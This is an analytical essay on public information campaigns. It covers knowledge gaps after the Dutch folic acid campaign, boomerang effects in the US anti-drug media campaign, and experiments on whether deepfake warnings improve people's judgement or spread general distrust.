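In September 1995 the Netherlands began a mass media campaign about folic acid, with a special emphasis on reaching women of low socioeconomic status. Folic acid is a vitamin that greatly reduces the risk of a baby having a neural tube defect such as spina bifida, but only if the mother takes it early enough. The official advice was to take a tablet daily from four weeks before conception until eight weeks after it. Television and radio commercials, magazine advertisements and posters in waiting rooms directed women to a free brochure at the pharmacist's.

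de Walle, van der Pal and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of mass media campaign to reduce socioeconomic differences in women's awareness*, compared 1,636 pregnant women who filled in a questionnaire before the campaign with 1,612 who did so a year later. Knowledge and use both rose a great deal, and the proportion who took the tablets for the whole advised period went from 4.8% to 21.0%. The gains differed by education.

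| Outcome | Rise among less educated women | Rise among highly educated women |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of folic acid before pregnancy | 36 points | 31 points |
| Took it for some of the advised period | 29 points | 31 points |
| Took it for the whole period | 15 points | 22 points |

The knowledge gap narrowed by five percentage points, while the gap in correct use widened by seven. De Walle and colleagues, however, report that the difference in use shrank slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. They used odds ratios, which compare the two groups' odds of taking the tablets. A group's odds are the share who take them divided by the share who don't. Both results can be right. If use rose from 2% to 17% in one group and from 6% to 28% in the other, the gap would grow from 4 points to 11 while the odds ratio fell from 3.1 to 1.9.

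Women can hear about folic acid without any effort, but to take it correctly they must start before conception and remember it every day for about three months. Unwillingness doesn't seem to explain the difference in use. Among women who knew the advice but had not followed it, 55% of the less educated said they would consider taking folic acid in a future pregnancy, compared with 38% of the highly educated.

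Two Dutch regions added a local folic acid campaign for women of low status, with briefings for health professionals, local media coverage, bus-stop posters and a stand at a pregnancy fair. According to *The Dutch Folic Acid Campaign* (2002), a thesis chapter, the local campaign made no detectable difference. The odds of correct folic acid use roughly tripled both with and without it, and less educated women were no more likely than others to notice the extra pamphlets.

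The gap grew much wider after the campaign ended. The campaign was a one-time effort, and no structural strategy followed until 2003 (de Jong-van den Berg, 2008, *Monitoring of the Folic Acid Supplementation Program in the Netherlands*). *Growing gap in folic acid intake with respect to level of education* reports that by then 59% of the more educated women took folic acid correctly, compared with 22% of the less educated. Use among the less educated had fallen over the previous three years. Educated women must have gone on learning from other sources, such as doctors, friends or magazines, once the commercials stopped.

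The programme still appears to have helped less educated women. Their rate of 22% in 2003 was more than four times the rate among all women before the campaign. Neural tube defects also fell from 11.4 to 6.5 per 10,000 after the government first issued its advice in 1993, although other causes may have contributed.

Research on quitting smoking shows a similar pattern. In a 2008 review, Jeff Niederdeppe and colleagues found that media campaigns were often less effective among disadvantaged smokers than among better-off ones, sometimes equally effective, and rarely more effective. They suggested that the groups might differ in how much of a campaign they see or hear, how strongly it motivates them, and whether they have the means to stay off cigarettes. The Dutch results point to the third difference. Less educated women gained at least as much awareness as the others, but fell behind on the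 part that required months of correct timing. An equitable campaign therefore needs to promote an easy action, offer practical help with it, and have enough money to continue after the message has reached better-off people.

### Gaps in attitude and use are not gaps in knowledge

After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the share of Swiss news that mentioned AI tripled, which made the launch a natural test of what heavy publicity does. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and another 1,500 in the summer of 2023, asking how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, such as granting a loan or releasing a prisoner. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24% to 30%.

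Acceptance stayed fairly stable among university graduates and fell among people with less education. On a five-point scale, graduates were about 0.15 points more accepting than people with only general education in 2022 and about 0.30 points more accepting in 2023, after adjusting for age, sex, language and other characteristics. Baumann and colleagues conclude that the gap widened, but across all seven decisions combined, the change is not clearly larger than chance could produce.

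Even if the change is real, it doesn't show who knows more. Someone may reject an AI parole system because she has read about biased algorithms or because she has seen a frightening film. The lower trust among better-informed Israelis also suggests that greater acceptance is not a sign of greater knowledge. The Swiss survey's only evidence about knowledge is that 96% of respondents in 2023 had heard of ChatGPT, which left little room for differences in basic awareness.

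The best recent figures on use come from Italy, where Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,533 people who had used an AI chatbot in the past year and 373 who had not for *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*. About 85% of the graduates were users, compared with 71% of the non-graduates. After controlling for age, sex, region and income, a graduate's odds of being a user were 1.7 times those of a non-graduate. People volunteered for the survey online, and only 31% of them were non-graduates, compared with 85% of the population, so these percentages don't describe Italy as a whole. The researchers think the real divide is probably larger.

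Of the non-users, 59.5% said they preferred not to use a chatbot or saw no point in it, and some of them may know a great deal about AI. The other 40.5% didn't know that chatbots existed or couldn't use them, and 70% of this group said help with understanding and using them might change their minds. A course could help this group. Savoldi and colleagues also asked about AI literacy, but only by having people rate themselves.

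Scored tests of the general public are rarer. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center gave about 11,000 American adults six multiple-choice questions on where AI appears in everyday life, such as in fitness trackers and email filters. Three in ten answered all six correctly, and highly educated people were much more likely to do so. This knowledge gap concerns recognising AI, not judging what it produces. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective* (Morisco, 2026) suggests that as almost everyone gains access to chatbots, inequality will shift to how well people evaluate the answers, with less educated people relying on them more directly. This is a theory, and the paper presents no data.

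### Would an AI campaign widen the gap?

The case that it would rests on four premises:

1. Educated people are more likely to meet the campaign and pay attention to it.
2. Among people who do, the educated learn more.
3. Educated people still have a lot to learn from it when it ends.
4. Less educated people don't catch up afterwards.

If all four hold, the gap in percentage points will be larger in the end. They hold to different degrees for an advertisement and a mass-enrolment course.

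**Exposure and attention.** The 1970 paper cites a campaign to teach the people of Cincinnati about the United Nations. The campaign reached mainly the better educated, the young and men, and its evaluators concluded that these were the people who needed it least. Television can avoid much of this, because watching it depends less on education than reading does, and a government can buy time during programmes that less educated people watch. People have to look for a course. Niederdeppe's *Beyond Knowledge Gaps* found that, among Americans, news that a celebrity had cancer or had died of it was more likely to send educated people looking for information. An advertisement for an AI course could easily have the same effect, so the first premise is much stronger for courses than for television.

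*The Knowledge Gap Across Modality* (2019) groups the causes of learning from news under opportunity, motivation and ability. A short rule on television requires little ability, while a text-based online course requires more. Knowledge gaps also tend to be smaller on personal matters. Yang and Grabe's *Knowledge acquisition gaps* reports an experiment with 123 South Koreans in which educated people understood the news equally well online and in a newspaper, but less educated people learned more from the newspaper. The sample was small and the material was news, but the result is a reason to worry about teaching beginners through web pages. A good course can compensate by letting people repeat a lesson or ask for help, which an advertisement can't do.

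An advertisement that teaches one fact soon has little left to teach graduates, because many already know it. The Dutch awareness figures fit this, since less educated people gained more. A course with several chapters has no such limit in practice, and graduates who finish it can go on to the next course.

An advertisement does less than a course to help latecomers catch up. It stops when the budget runs out, and a gap like the folic acid gap of 2003 may follow. A course can stay online for years, so latecomers could in principle catch up if somebody keeps it current and brings them to it.

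The size of the effect matters as well as its direction. In the earlier example, 40% of graduates and 20% of other people know a fact. Suppose 80% of both groups see an advertisement about it. Among viewers who didn't know the fact, 10% of graduates and 8% of other people learn it. Suppose also that 2% of graduates and 0.5% of other people finish a course that teaches the fact to everyone who completes it. Those completion rates are generous, since about 0.06% of Swedes had finished Elements of AI by 2021.

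| | Gain among graduates | Gain among others | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | 4.8 points | 5.1 points | 0.3 points narrower |
| Course | 1.2 points | 0.4 points | 0.8 points wider |

The advertisement narrows the gap even though graduates learn more readily, because a larger share of non-graduates don't yet know the fact. With these starting levels and equal exposure, it does so as long as the less educated learn at more than three-quarters of the graduates' rate. The course widens the gap, but only slightly, because so few people finish it. The gap between finishers and everyone else may be much larger than the table shows, since finishers learn far more than one fact.

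Organisers could remove much of this bias by not relying on people to find courses themselves. Employers could offer a course during paid hours to cleaners and drivers as well as office staff, and libraries or adult education centres could run it with a tutor. The American course delivered by text message doesn't require a laptop, though people still have to sign up. None of these measures guarantees equal results, as the Dutch local campaign showed, so organisers need to check who finishes and what they learn.

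Checking whether a campaign widened or narrowed knowledge inequality takes a larger survey than governments usually pay for. Detecting that one education group gained five points more than another takes roughly 12,500 interviews, as many as the same comparison between two regions.

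## When campaigns produce the opposite of what was intended

A boomerang effect is a change in the opposite direction to the one intended, compared with what would have happened without the campaign. If 20% of teenagers would have tried marijuana anyway and 22% try it after a campaign against it, the campaign has boomeranged. If 20% try it either way, the campaign has had no effect. Young people in Vancouver described something like the second outcome in interviews for *Perceptions of a drug prevention public service announcement campaign among street-involved youth*. Most found the stories and characters in the Canadian government's anti-drug advertisements unrealistic, and the advertisements did not change their drug use.

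A side effect is a change in something other than what the campaign set out to change. *Just say know*, a history of British drug education, describes a survey of 700 people aged 13 to 20 before and after a heroin campaign in the 1980s. Afterwards they knew more about the health risks and said they would be less likely to accept heroin from a friend, as the government had hoped. But more of them also wrongly believed that using heroin inevitably leads to death. A warning about AI fakes would have a side effect if it made people doubt real photographs.

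Reverse causation can make a campaign appear to have backfired in survey data, because people who are already interested in a behaviour are more likely to notice advertisements about it. Suppose a campaign against marijuana changes nobody's mind. Of 1,000 teenagers who have never used marijuana, 200 are curious about it. Half of the curious teenagers and seven in eight of the others firmly intend to avoid it. Curious teenagers are more likely to notice the advertisements, so 60% of them remember many, compared with 45% of the others. The advertisements then look harmful even though they had no effect, because 78% of the 480 teenagers who remember many of them firmly intend to avoid marijuana, compared with 82% of the other 520.

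### The American anti-drug campaign

Those invented percentages are close to the real ones from the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, the best-known case of a possible boomerang. The US government spent nearly $1 billion on it between 1998 and 2004, mainly to stop people aged 9 to 18 from starting to use drugs. *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) summarises the official evaluation, on which Hornik had worked. Some advertisements showed young people how to refuse drugs. Others told them most of their peers did not use drugs, or suggested better ways to spend their time, with slogans such as "Soccer: My Anti-Drug". A third group showed the damage drugs do, for example to schoolwork and sport.

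Orwin, Cadell and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign*, report that 56% of the television advertising for young people focused on the damage drugs do. In October 2002, after discouraging interim results, the campaign switched almost entirely to advertising about the harm marijuana does. It also moved its main target from ages 11–14 to ages 14–16 and began testing every television advertisement before broadcast.

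The campaign reached its audience. More than 94% of young people reported seeing or hearing at least one anti-drug message a month, and the typical number was two or three a week.

To measure the effects, the research company Westat and the University of Pennsylvania interviewed the same young people up to four times, about a year apart. The number of participants fell from 8,117 in the first round to 5,126 in the fourth, partly because people left the study when they turned 19. Each later round reached between 86% and 93% of those still eligible. Participants heard the questions through headphones and answered on a touch screen, so their parents could not listen in. They also watched recent campaign advertisements and said how often they had seen them.

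The evaluators had no survey from before the campaign, and the campaign ran in every part of the country. They compared young people who had seen more of the advertising with similar ones who had seen less, accounting for family background, television habits, appetite for risk and many other factors. They also compared exposure in one survey round with answers in the next. Westat's *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign*, a technical appendix, explains that this order guards against reverse causation, since next year's opinion can't affect what someone saw this year.

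The precaution doesn't fully solve the problem in the invented example, because a curious 13-year-old may notice the advertisements now and still be curious at 14. The evaluators also adjusted for each person's earlier answers, which helps to the extent that those answers reflect curiosity.

The table shows the results for young people who had not used marijuana, as reported in *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

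| Outcome | What higher exposure predicted one round later |
|---|---|
| Belief that marijuana has bad consequences | No difference |
| Firm intention to avoid marijuana | Weaker intention, on one of two measures of exposure |
| Sense that friends and parents disapprove | Weaker |
| Belief that other young people use marijuana | Stronger |
| Starting to use marijuana | No difference over the whole campaign, but more starting in one period and in some subgroups |

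Of the young people who had seen fewer than four advertisements a month, 82.3% said in the next survey round that they definitely intended to avoid marijuana, compared with 78.4% of those who had seen 12 or more. If the two groups were the same size, that gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05, which is as large as the average benefit of a health campaign but in the opposite direction.

Even if advertising caused the gap, the campaign may not be responsible. The evaluators separately measured exposure to anti-drug advertising from any source and exposure to the campaign's own recent advertisements. GAO reports that only the broader measure predicted weaker intentions. But remembering the campaign's own advertisements did predict a weaker sense of disapproval and a stronger belief that other young people used marijuana.

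With so many outcomes, subgroups and periods tested, chance alone would produce some significant results. But those should be favourable about as often as unfavourable, and the significant delayed effects on young people who had not used marijuana were mostly unfavourable. It is therefore hard to dismiss the whole pattern on the basis of one weak result.

### Why an advertisement might backfire

The evaluators' preferred explanation is that the advertisements made drug use look common. A government that keeps telling teenagers to refuse marijuana implies that people keep offering it to them. Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign* quotes the evaluators' suggestion that beliefs about other young people's marijuana use might link the advertisements to the unfavourable results. Young people who remembered more of the campaign's advertisements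 were more likely to think their peers used marijuana regularly, both over the whole campaign and in the period after the 2002 changes. However, teenagers whose friends talk about marijuana may also pay more attention to advertisements about it.

An experiment in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were stealing pieces of fossilised wood, avoids that difficulty. Robert Cialdini and colleagues marked pieces of wood and put up signs with different wording. Visitors stole about 8% of the marked pieces when a sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, but less than 2% when it only asked them not to take any. The wording of a warning can therefore change behaviour by changing what people think others do, though stealing a souvenir is a much smaller decision than trying a drug.

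Hornik and Jacobsohn also suggest that young people learned nothing new from the campaign. Young people already heard about drugs from teachers, parents and television programmes, and the campaign added about a minute a week. This could explain why the campaign failed to help, but not why it would do harm.

Resistance to being told what to do, which psychologists call reactance, could cause harm by making a forbidden act attractive as a way to assert independence. In the interview study *Perspectives on substance use among youth with chronic medical conditions*, reactance against rules reinforced substance use for some participants. They were talking about rules in general, so this is weak evidence about advertisements.

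Exaggeration may be another cause. In an experiment with 418 students in Philadelphia, Yzer and colleagues showed some of them advertisements claiming that marijuana leads to harder drugs. Those students then held weaker anti-marijuana norms than students who saw a control programme. Perhaps they knew people who smoked marijuana and used no other drugs, though the experiment doesn't show that this was why.

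### The dispute over the evaluation

The campaign's sponsor, the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP), rejected the findings. It argued that the effects of advertising are too hard to separate from other influences, and that major companies instead test advertisements in advance and look for correlations with what consumers think and do. GAO replied that ONDCP had promised the evaluation would show whether the campaign worked, and had used its interim results to redesign the campaign. In 2002, a panel of outside experts had called the evaluation "pretty impressive", given that it had no baseline or random assignment.

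ONDCP also pointed out that teenage marijuana use was falling nationally. Nancy Kingsbury of GAO told Youth Today that ONDCP began offering these trends to Congress as evidence once it was clear that the evaluation would not show an effect. But the decline in one major survey began before the full campaign did. Teenage pregnancy and youth crime had also fallen sharply, and anti-drug advertisements presumably did not cause those declines.

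Another objection was that the interviews had caused the harm, because asking people repeatedly about drugs might make drug use seem normal. But that would have affected everyone in the study, whatever advertising they had seen. It could explain a rise across the whole sample but not, without some further assumption, a difference between people with high and low exposure.

GAO found credible evidence that the campaign had not reduced drug use, and advised Congress to consider limiting its budget. Congress provided $60 million for 2008, less than half of the $130 million requested, and GAO says Senate staff gave its report as one reason. The campaign had some success with parents. Those who had seen more of it talked to their children about drugs more often, but the evaluators found no sign that this changed what the children did.

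A later academic re-assessment concluded that the campaign was probably ineffective but that the evidence of harm was insufficient. It also argued that the evaluation could never have proved success. Young people who see many anti-drug advertisements learn what adults want to hear, so a fall in the drug use they report could mean only that they are hiding it. It proposed instead a controlled comparison of several media markets, with drug tests to check people's answers. The criticism is fair, but hiding drug use would make a campaign look better than it was, so it can't explain the unfavourable results.

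The combined evidence makes a large benefit for young people very unlikely. A small boomerang effect is still possible, but a study that could not randomly assign exposure to the advertising can't establish one.

### A better result from a different message

In 2005 ONDCP replaced the campaign with Above the Influence, which presented marijuana as a threat to teenagers' independence and plans. One advertisement ended with the line "Getting messed up is just another way of leaving yourself behind." *Assessing Media Campaigns Linking Marijuana Non-Use with Autonomy and Aspirations* (Slater, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) followed 3,236 students in 20 American communities from about the age of 12. Ohio State University's *National anti-drug campaign succeeds in lowering marijuana use, study suggests* reports that 8% of those who remembered the campaign had taken up marijuana by the end of the study,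 compared with 12% of those who did not remember it. ONDCP's *Campaign Effectiveness* presents the study as independent evidence that the new campaign worked.

The researchers also asked students whether they had seen two slogans that didn't exist, such as "Don't drink, don't smoke, don't croak". Students who claimed to remember a fake slogan were more likely than others to see avoiding marijuana as part of their independence. Their odds were 1.6 times as high, compared with 1.8 times for students who remembered the real campaign. Because the fake advertisements never ran, some of the apparent benefit must come from the kind of student who says yes to such questions. Slater and colleagues adjusted for this. The real slogan was also much more strongly linked to lower marijuana use than the fake ones were, which is harder to explain in this way.

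A local campaign in the same study provides better evidence for the message itself. Slater and colleagues randomly chose ten of the 20 communities to receive posters, leaflets and training based on a similar theme of independence. At the end, students there had about 40% lower odds of having used marijuana. Posters and gifts in schools, also assigned at random, made no clear difference, perhaps because the national campaign was already spreading the same message. These results fit the idea that teenagers resist orders and respond better to an appeal to their independence, but the study didn't compare that appeal with a direct warning.

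In the original campaign, the link between seeing more advertisements and starting to use marijuana was especially clear among girls and among those aged 12½ to 13. In HealthDay's *Anti-drug message may reach young girls but not older ones*, Christopher Carpenter and colleagues suggest that girls of about 13 or 14 may be especially receptive to Above the Influence, whereas most older teenagers have already made up their minds. The people a good message helps most may also be the ones a bad message harms most, though subgroup findings are often due to chance.

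### Trials of individual advertisements

Few researchers have tested anti-drug advertisements with random assignment. *The effectiveness of anti-illicit-drug public-service announcements* (Werb, Mills and DeBeck, 2011) found seven such trials with 5,428 people and four observational studies with 17,404. One trial found a significant reduction in people's intention to use drugs, while two found a significant increase. Pooling the trials with suitable data showed no significant effect. The observational studies together suggested a 4% reduction in drug use, but their results differed so much that the average means little.

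In the largest trial, by Fishbein and colleagues, 3,608 students each watched either six of 30 anti-drug advertisements or a control programme. Sixteen advertisements scored better than the control, eight about the same and six worse. The five best were about heroin and methamphetamine, and the five worst were about marijuana or self-esteem. Werb and colleagues take the low scores to mean that those advertisements increased students' intention to use drugs. But the scores came from students' own assessments immediately after watching, so they don't show what the students would do later.

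Testing advertisements in advance may not prevent a boomerang. Young people in the national evaluation liked the campaign's advertisements, and liked the later ones more, yet the stricter testing after 2002 brought no measurable benefit. Asking viewers whether an advertisement is convincing can miss its effect on what they think their friends do. Asking "How many people your age do this?" would at least check for the problem the evaluators suspected.

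### How uncommon boomerangs are

The anti-drug campaign is famous partly because its result was unusual. On average, the health campaigns in the meta-analyses had small effects in the intended direction, although a few could still have done harm. Some apparent boomerang effects are also due to chance. If researchers evaluated 1,000 campaigns that had no effect, using the usual 5% significance level, about 25 would appear to have done statistically significant harm.

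Research on factual corrections is also reassuring. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and reported in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) that none reliably backfired. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their side. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had reported that some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction, which led many people to conclude that corrections tend to strengthen false beliefs.

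A government therefore has little reason to fear that telling people "Chatbots sometimes invent sources" will make them believe the opposite. The finding is less relevant to campaigns against a behaviour. Wood and Porter measured what people believed soon after reading a correction. The suspected boomerang effect in the anti-drug campaign appeared about a year later and concerned what teenagers thought was normal. Someone can believe every fact in an advertisement and still conclude from it that everyone else does what it warns against.

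### A campaign against cheating with AI

A campaign against students' use of AI to cheat would run this risk. A warning that "thousands of students are handing in essays written by AI" also tells an honest student that her classmates are avoiding the work. She may feel foolish for not joining them, especially if marks are relative. This prediction is based on an analogy with the marijuana and petrified wood cases, and cheating differs from both because other students' cheating can put her at a disadvantage.

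A small shift among honest students can outweigh a larger one among cheats. Suppose that 2,000 of a university's 10,000 students hand in AI-written work against the rules. If a campaign persuades 10% of them to stop but leads 3% of the 8,000 honest students to start, 200 students stop and 240 start, so cheating rises. If 6,000 students were already cheating, the same percentages would mean 600 stopping and 120 starting. The risk of backfiring is therefore greatest while cheating is rare, which is also when officials may be keenest to warn about it.

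Telling students that most of their classmates write their own essays would avoid suggesting that using AI to write them is common, but the claim has to be true. Students who know otherwise would stop trusting the campaign, and a figure that was right in September could be wrong by June. It would be safer to leave out how many students use AI and explain the rule instead, for example "You may use AI to check your grammar, but not to write your argument". That would also help students who break the rule because they don't know it.

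Other AI campaigns are less likely to backfire in this way. People don't want to be defrauded, even if they learn that many others lose money to imitated voices. Sceptical adults are more likely to resist when a government urges them to start using AI, but with a mass-enrolment course they would probably do so by not enrolling.

A university system could test whether a campaign against submitting AI-written work backfires before launching it nationally. It could run the advertisements on randomly chosen campuses, then anonymously survey students on every campus about whether they had submitted AI-written work and how many of their classmates they thought had. Because students may lie about cheating even in an anonymous survey, it should also compare a sample of essays with short interviews in which students explain what they wrote. If students who were shown the advertisements gave higher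 estimates of their classmates' cheating than students elsewhere, the organisers would have reason to change the message, even if cheating itself had not yet increased.

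## Whether warnings about AI content sharpen judgement or spread distrust

A campaign that warns people about AI fakes can make them more suspicious without making them better at telling real from fake. If they believe fewer fake videos only because they now believe fewer videos of any kind, the campaign has spread distrust. Researchers distinguish better judgement from general distrust by measuring discernment, which is belief in true items minus belief in false ones.

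Suppose people believe 70% of the real videos they see and 40% of the fake ones. Their discernment, the gap between the two, is 30 percentage points. If a warning lowers both figures by ten points, to 60% and 30%, discernment does not change. But a ministry that tested people only on fake videos could report that the warning had cut deception by a quarter.

People may even make more mistakes after a warning, because most videos are real. If 5 in every 100 videos are fake, people believe 2 fakes and doubt 28.5 real videos before the warning, a total of 30.5 mistakes. Afterwards they believe 1.5 fakes and doubt 38 real videos, a total of 39.5.

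| Fakes in every 100 videos | Mistakes before the warning | Mistakes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1 | 39.9 |
| 5 | 30.5 | 39.5 |
| 50 | 35 | 35 |
| 80 | 38 | 32 |

Some mistakes do more harm than others, though. If 5 in 100 videos are fake, the warning stops a viewer from believing 0.5 fakes on average and makes them doubt 9.5 more real videos, so it is worthwhile only if believing a fake does more than 19 times as much harm as doubting a real video. Warnings about phone calls asking for money easily meet that threshold, since hanging up on a real daughter wastes a minute and paying a fraudster may cost thousands. Political videos are a harder case, because voters who doubt real recordings lose one of their best sources on what politicians have said.

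The share of fakes in a feed also varies, and general suspicion is more useful when that share is high. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) describes, for example, hundreds of AI-generated videos that spread on X after American and Israeli strikes on Iran. A former French ambassador to Israel shared one that showed missiles falling on Tel Aviv.

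The gap between belief in real videos and belief in fakes can mislead when people start out believing nearly everything. Suppose they believe 95% of real videos and 80% of fakes, a gap of 15 points. If they become more suspicious but no better at spotting fakes, the figures might fall to 74% and 44%. The gap would double because more of the fakes were borderline to begin with, so the added suspicion changed more judgements about them. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, avoid this by separately estimating how well people tell true from false and how readily they call anything true. They also measure people's tendency to accept whatever suits their own views.

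### The first experiments on deepfake warnings

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made video in which someone appears to say or do something that never happened. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments, run in 2020, on what happens when people read about deepfakes just before watching a political video. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw a real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also read a warning, placed above the video, that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said.

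Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 to 3. The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and suspicion of the real video by 0.73 points. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the warning helped people tell the videos apart.

The second experiment showed 1,925 people a genuine 2002 clip of the politician Mitt Romney promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All of them knew that he was a Republican, and the position was unusual in his party. Among those who read the warning, 34.6% thought the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% of the others. Though accurate, the warning also misled some people about Romney's record, as those who read it were 14.1 percentage points less likely to say that he had ever supported access to abortion.

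Ternovski and colleagues caution that they tested only one kind of message, an alarming one like those in news headlines, and showed it right next to the video. In ordinary life, the effect could fade before people see a political clip, or grow if they hear such warnings every week.

Lewis et al. (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, found that people were poor at spotting a high-quality deepfake with or without a warning. Without one, 32.9% of people who saw a deepfake among other videos noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine videos. The researchers warned other participants that at least one of the five videos they saw was a deepfake. Only 21.6% of this group identified only the deepfake, close to the 20% expected from picking one video at random. The rest wrongly labelled at least one genuine video a deepfake.

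### An explainer video and lessons in spotting flaws

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025), a Canadian study of 897 participants, is the closest test of a message a campaign might broadcast. Some participants watched a calm two-minute video about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce a fake news story, using one about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes as the example. Others watched a similar video about AI art, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items, four real and four AI-made, had happened.

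People who watched the disinformation video had 1.16 times the odds of calling an item fake. Someone who would otherwise have called half the items fake would call about 54% of them fake after watching it. The increase was similar for real and fake news, and the video did not make people better at telling the two apart. Every group did this barely better than if they had guessed.

Even the rise in suspicion is uncertain, because the analysis that found it treated each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people, which exaggerates precision. When Tulin and colleagues gave each person one score for the tendency to say "fake", the differences between the groups could have been due to chance. The safest reading is that the video taught people nothing useful about judging news and may have made them slightly more distrustful.

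More specific lessons have done better. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that brief tips about particular flaws in AI images helped people identify fakes without making them more suspicious of real photographs. The researchers suggest that this worked because participants judged images without headlines and saw the tips only once. In another study, repeated lessons on such flaws had led people to call more images synthetic.

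*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that intelligence analysts became more accurate on real images after a short, expert-led lesson on image flaws, whereas earlier training had often made people doubt such images. A public campaign may not achieve the same result, because analysts judge evidence for a living and a campaign can't provide an expert for everyone. Tips about flaws also go out of date as image generators improve.

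### The dispute over general scepticism

Research on older kinds of misinformation raises the same worry. In 2022, researchers showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips on judging news or reports about the spread of misinformation. In the United States, five of the six versions reduced belief in false claims by 0.14 to 0.37 points on a four-point scale, but four of the six also made people doubt true claims more, by 0.10 to 0.13 points.

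Belief in false claims fell by more than belief in true ones, but only the fact-checks clearly improved discernment in the United States. In Poland, none of the posts improved it, and reports that covered misinformation without indicating its real extent made it worse. In Hong Kong, the effects were too small to separate from chance. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, both the benefits and the harm had disappeared.

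Later reviews disagree about whether such scepticism is a general problem. Much of the argument concerns "inoculation", which shows people a small dose of a manipulative technique, often in a game or short video, so they can recognise it later. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They concluded that games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news without making them more sceptical overall.

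*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which covers 30 experiments with 30,530 people, found that inoculation and media literacy training made participants more likely to call items false but no better at telling true items from false ones. An earlier reanalysis of five studies of two inoculation games found the same pattern.

Both reviews measure ability separately from suspicion, so simple subtraction can't explain their disagreement. They may have included different experiments, and the second also covered other kinds of training. Two researchers on the more favourable review, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, are prominent advocates of inoculation, though that doesn't make their analysis wrong. Nobody can predict the result from the type of lesson, so a government should test its own message on true items as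 well as false ones.

In the less favourable review, people did become better at telling true from false when researchers paid them for correct answers. This suggests a different explanation for poor performance, because some of them must already have had the ability and needed a reason to use it. A campaign can't pay everyone it reaches, but it can concentrate on situations where people have their own reasons to be careful, such as a request for money.

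### When people know that a video is fake

Labels on individual videos seem to avoid creating general distrust, since they identify exactly which item to disregard. The EU's AI Act requires those who publish a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. But a video may still influence people who notice an accurate label and believe it.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which people were shown a made-up confession. The second, with 275 participants, used a video of a fictional local official admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some people watched an actor's real performance and others watched a deepfake of it. A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Participants then rated whether the official was guilty, from −3 (definitely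 not) to 3 (definitely yes).

| Warning before the video | Guilt rating after the deepfake | Guilt rating after the real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video has been flagged as a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group's average rating was −0.29. Anyone who fully disregarded the deepfake should give about the same rating, but those who had read that this specific video was fake averaged 0.62. The specific warning removed just under two-thirds of the video's influence. Many people who said they believed the warning still relied on the confession.

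The set-up may explain part of that. The official, the bribe and the deepfake were all fictional, and some participants may have assumed the researchers had shown them the video for a reason and treated it as a clue in a story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

The general warning reduced reliance on the real confession as well as the fake one, which is consistent with the worry that warnings spread distrust. It reduced reliance on the fake twice as much, which would mean better discernment, but with only about 40 people in each group, chance could explain that difference. The warned viewers also did not rate the deepfake as more likely to be fake than unwarned viewers did, so they may simply have become more reluctant to declare anyone guilty.

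A larger experiment confirmed that specific warnings work only in part. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) asked 1,250 people in Britain to read about a hit-and-run accident. Most of them then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness blamed a local politician. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake made people less inclined to think him guilty, but still more inclined than people who had never seen the video. Stopping a fake from spreading is therefore better than labelling it, but no public campaign can stop the spread.

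Valenzuela and Herasimenka summarise the broadest review so far, by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based consortium of researchers. It pools 60 results from 24 randomised trials, which had 33,801 participants according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. The most reliable countermeasure was giving people information before they saw a falsehood, such as a short explanation of how AI produces text or a reminder that it makes errors. This reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. If half of people would otherwise have believed a false item, roughly 33% to 43% would still believe it.

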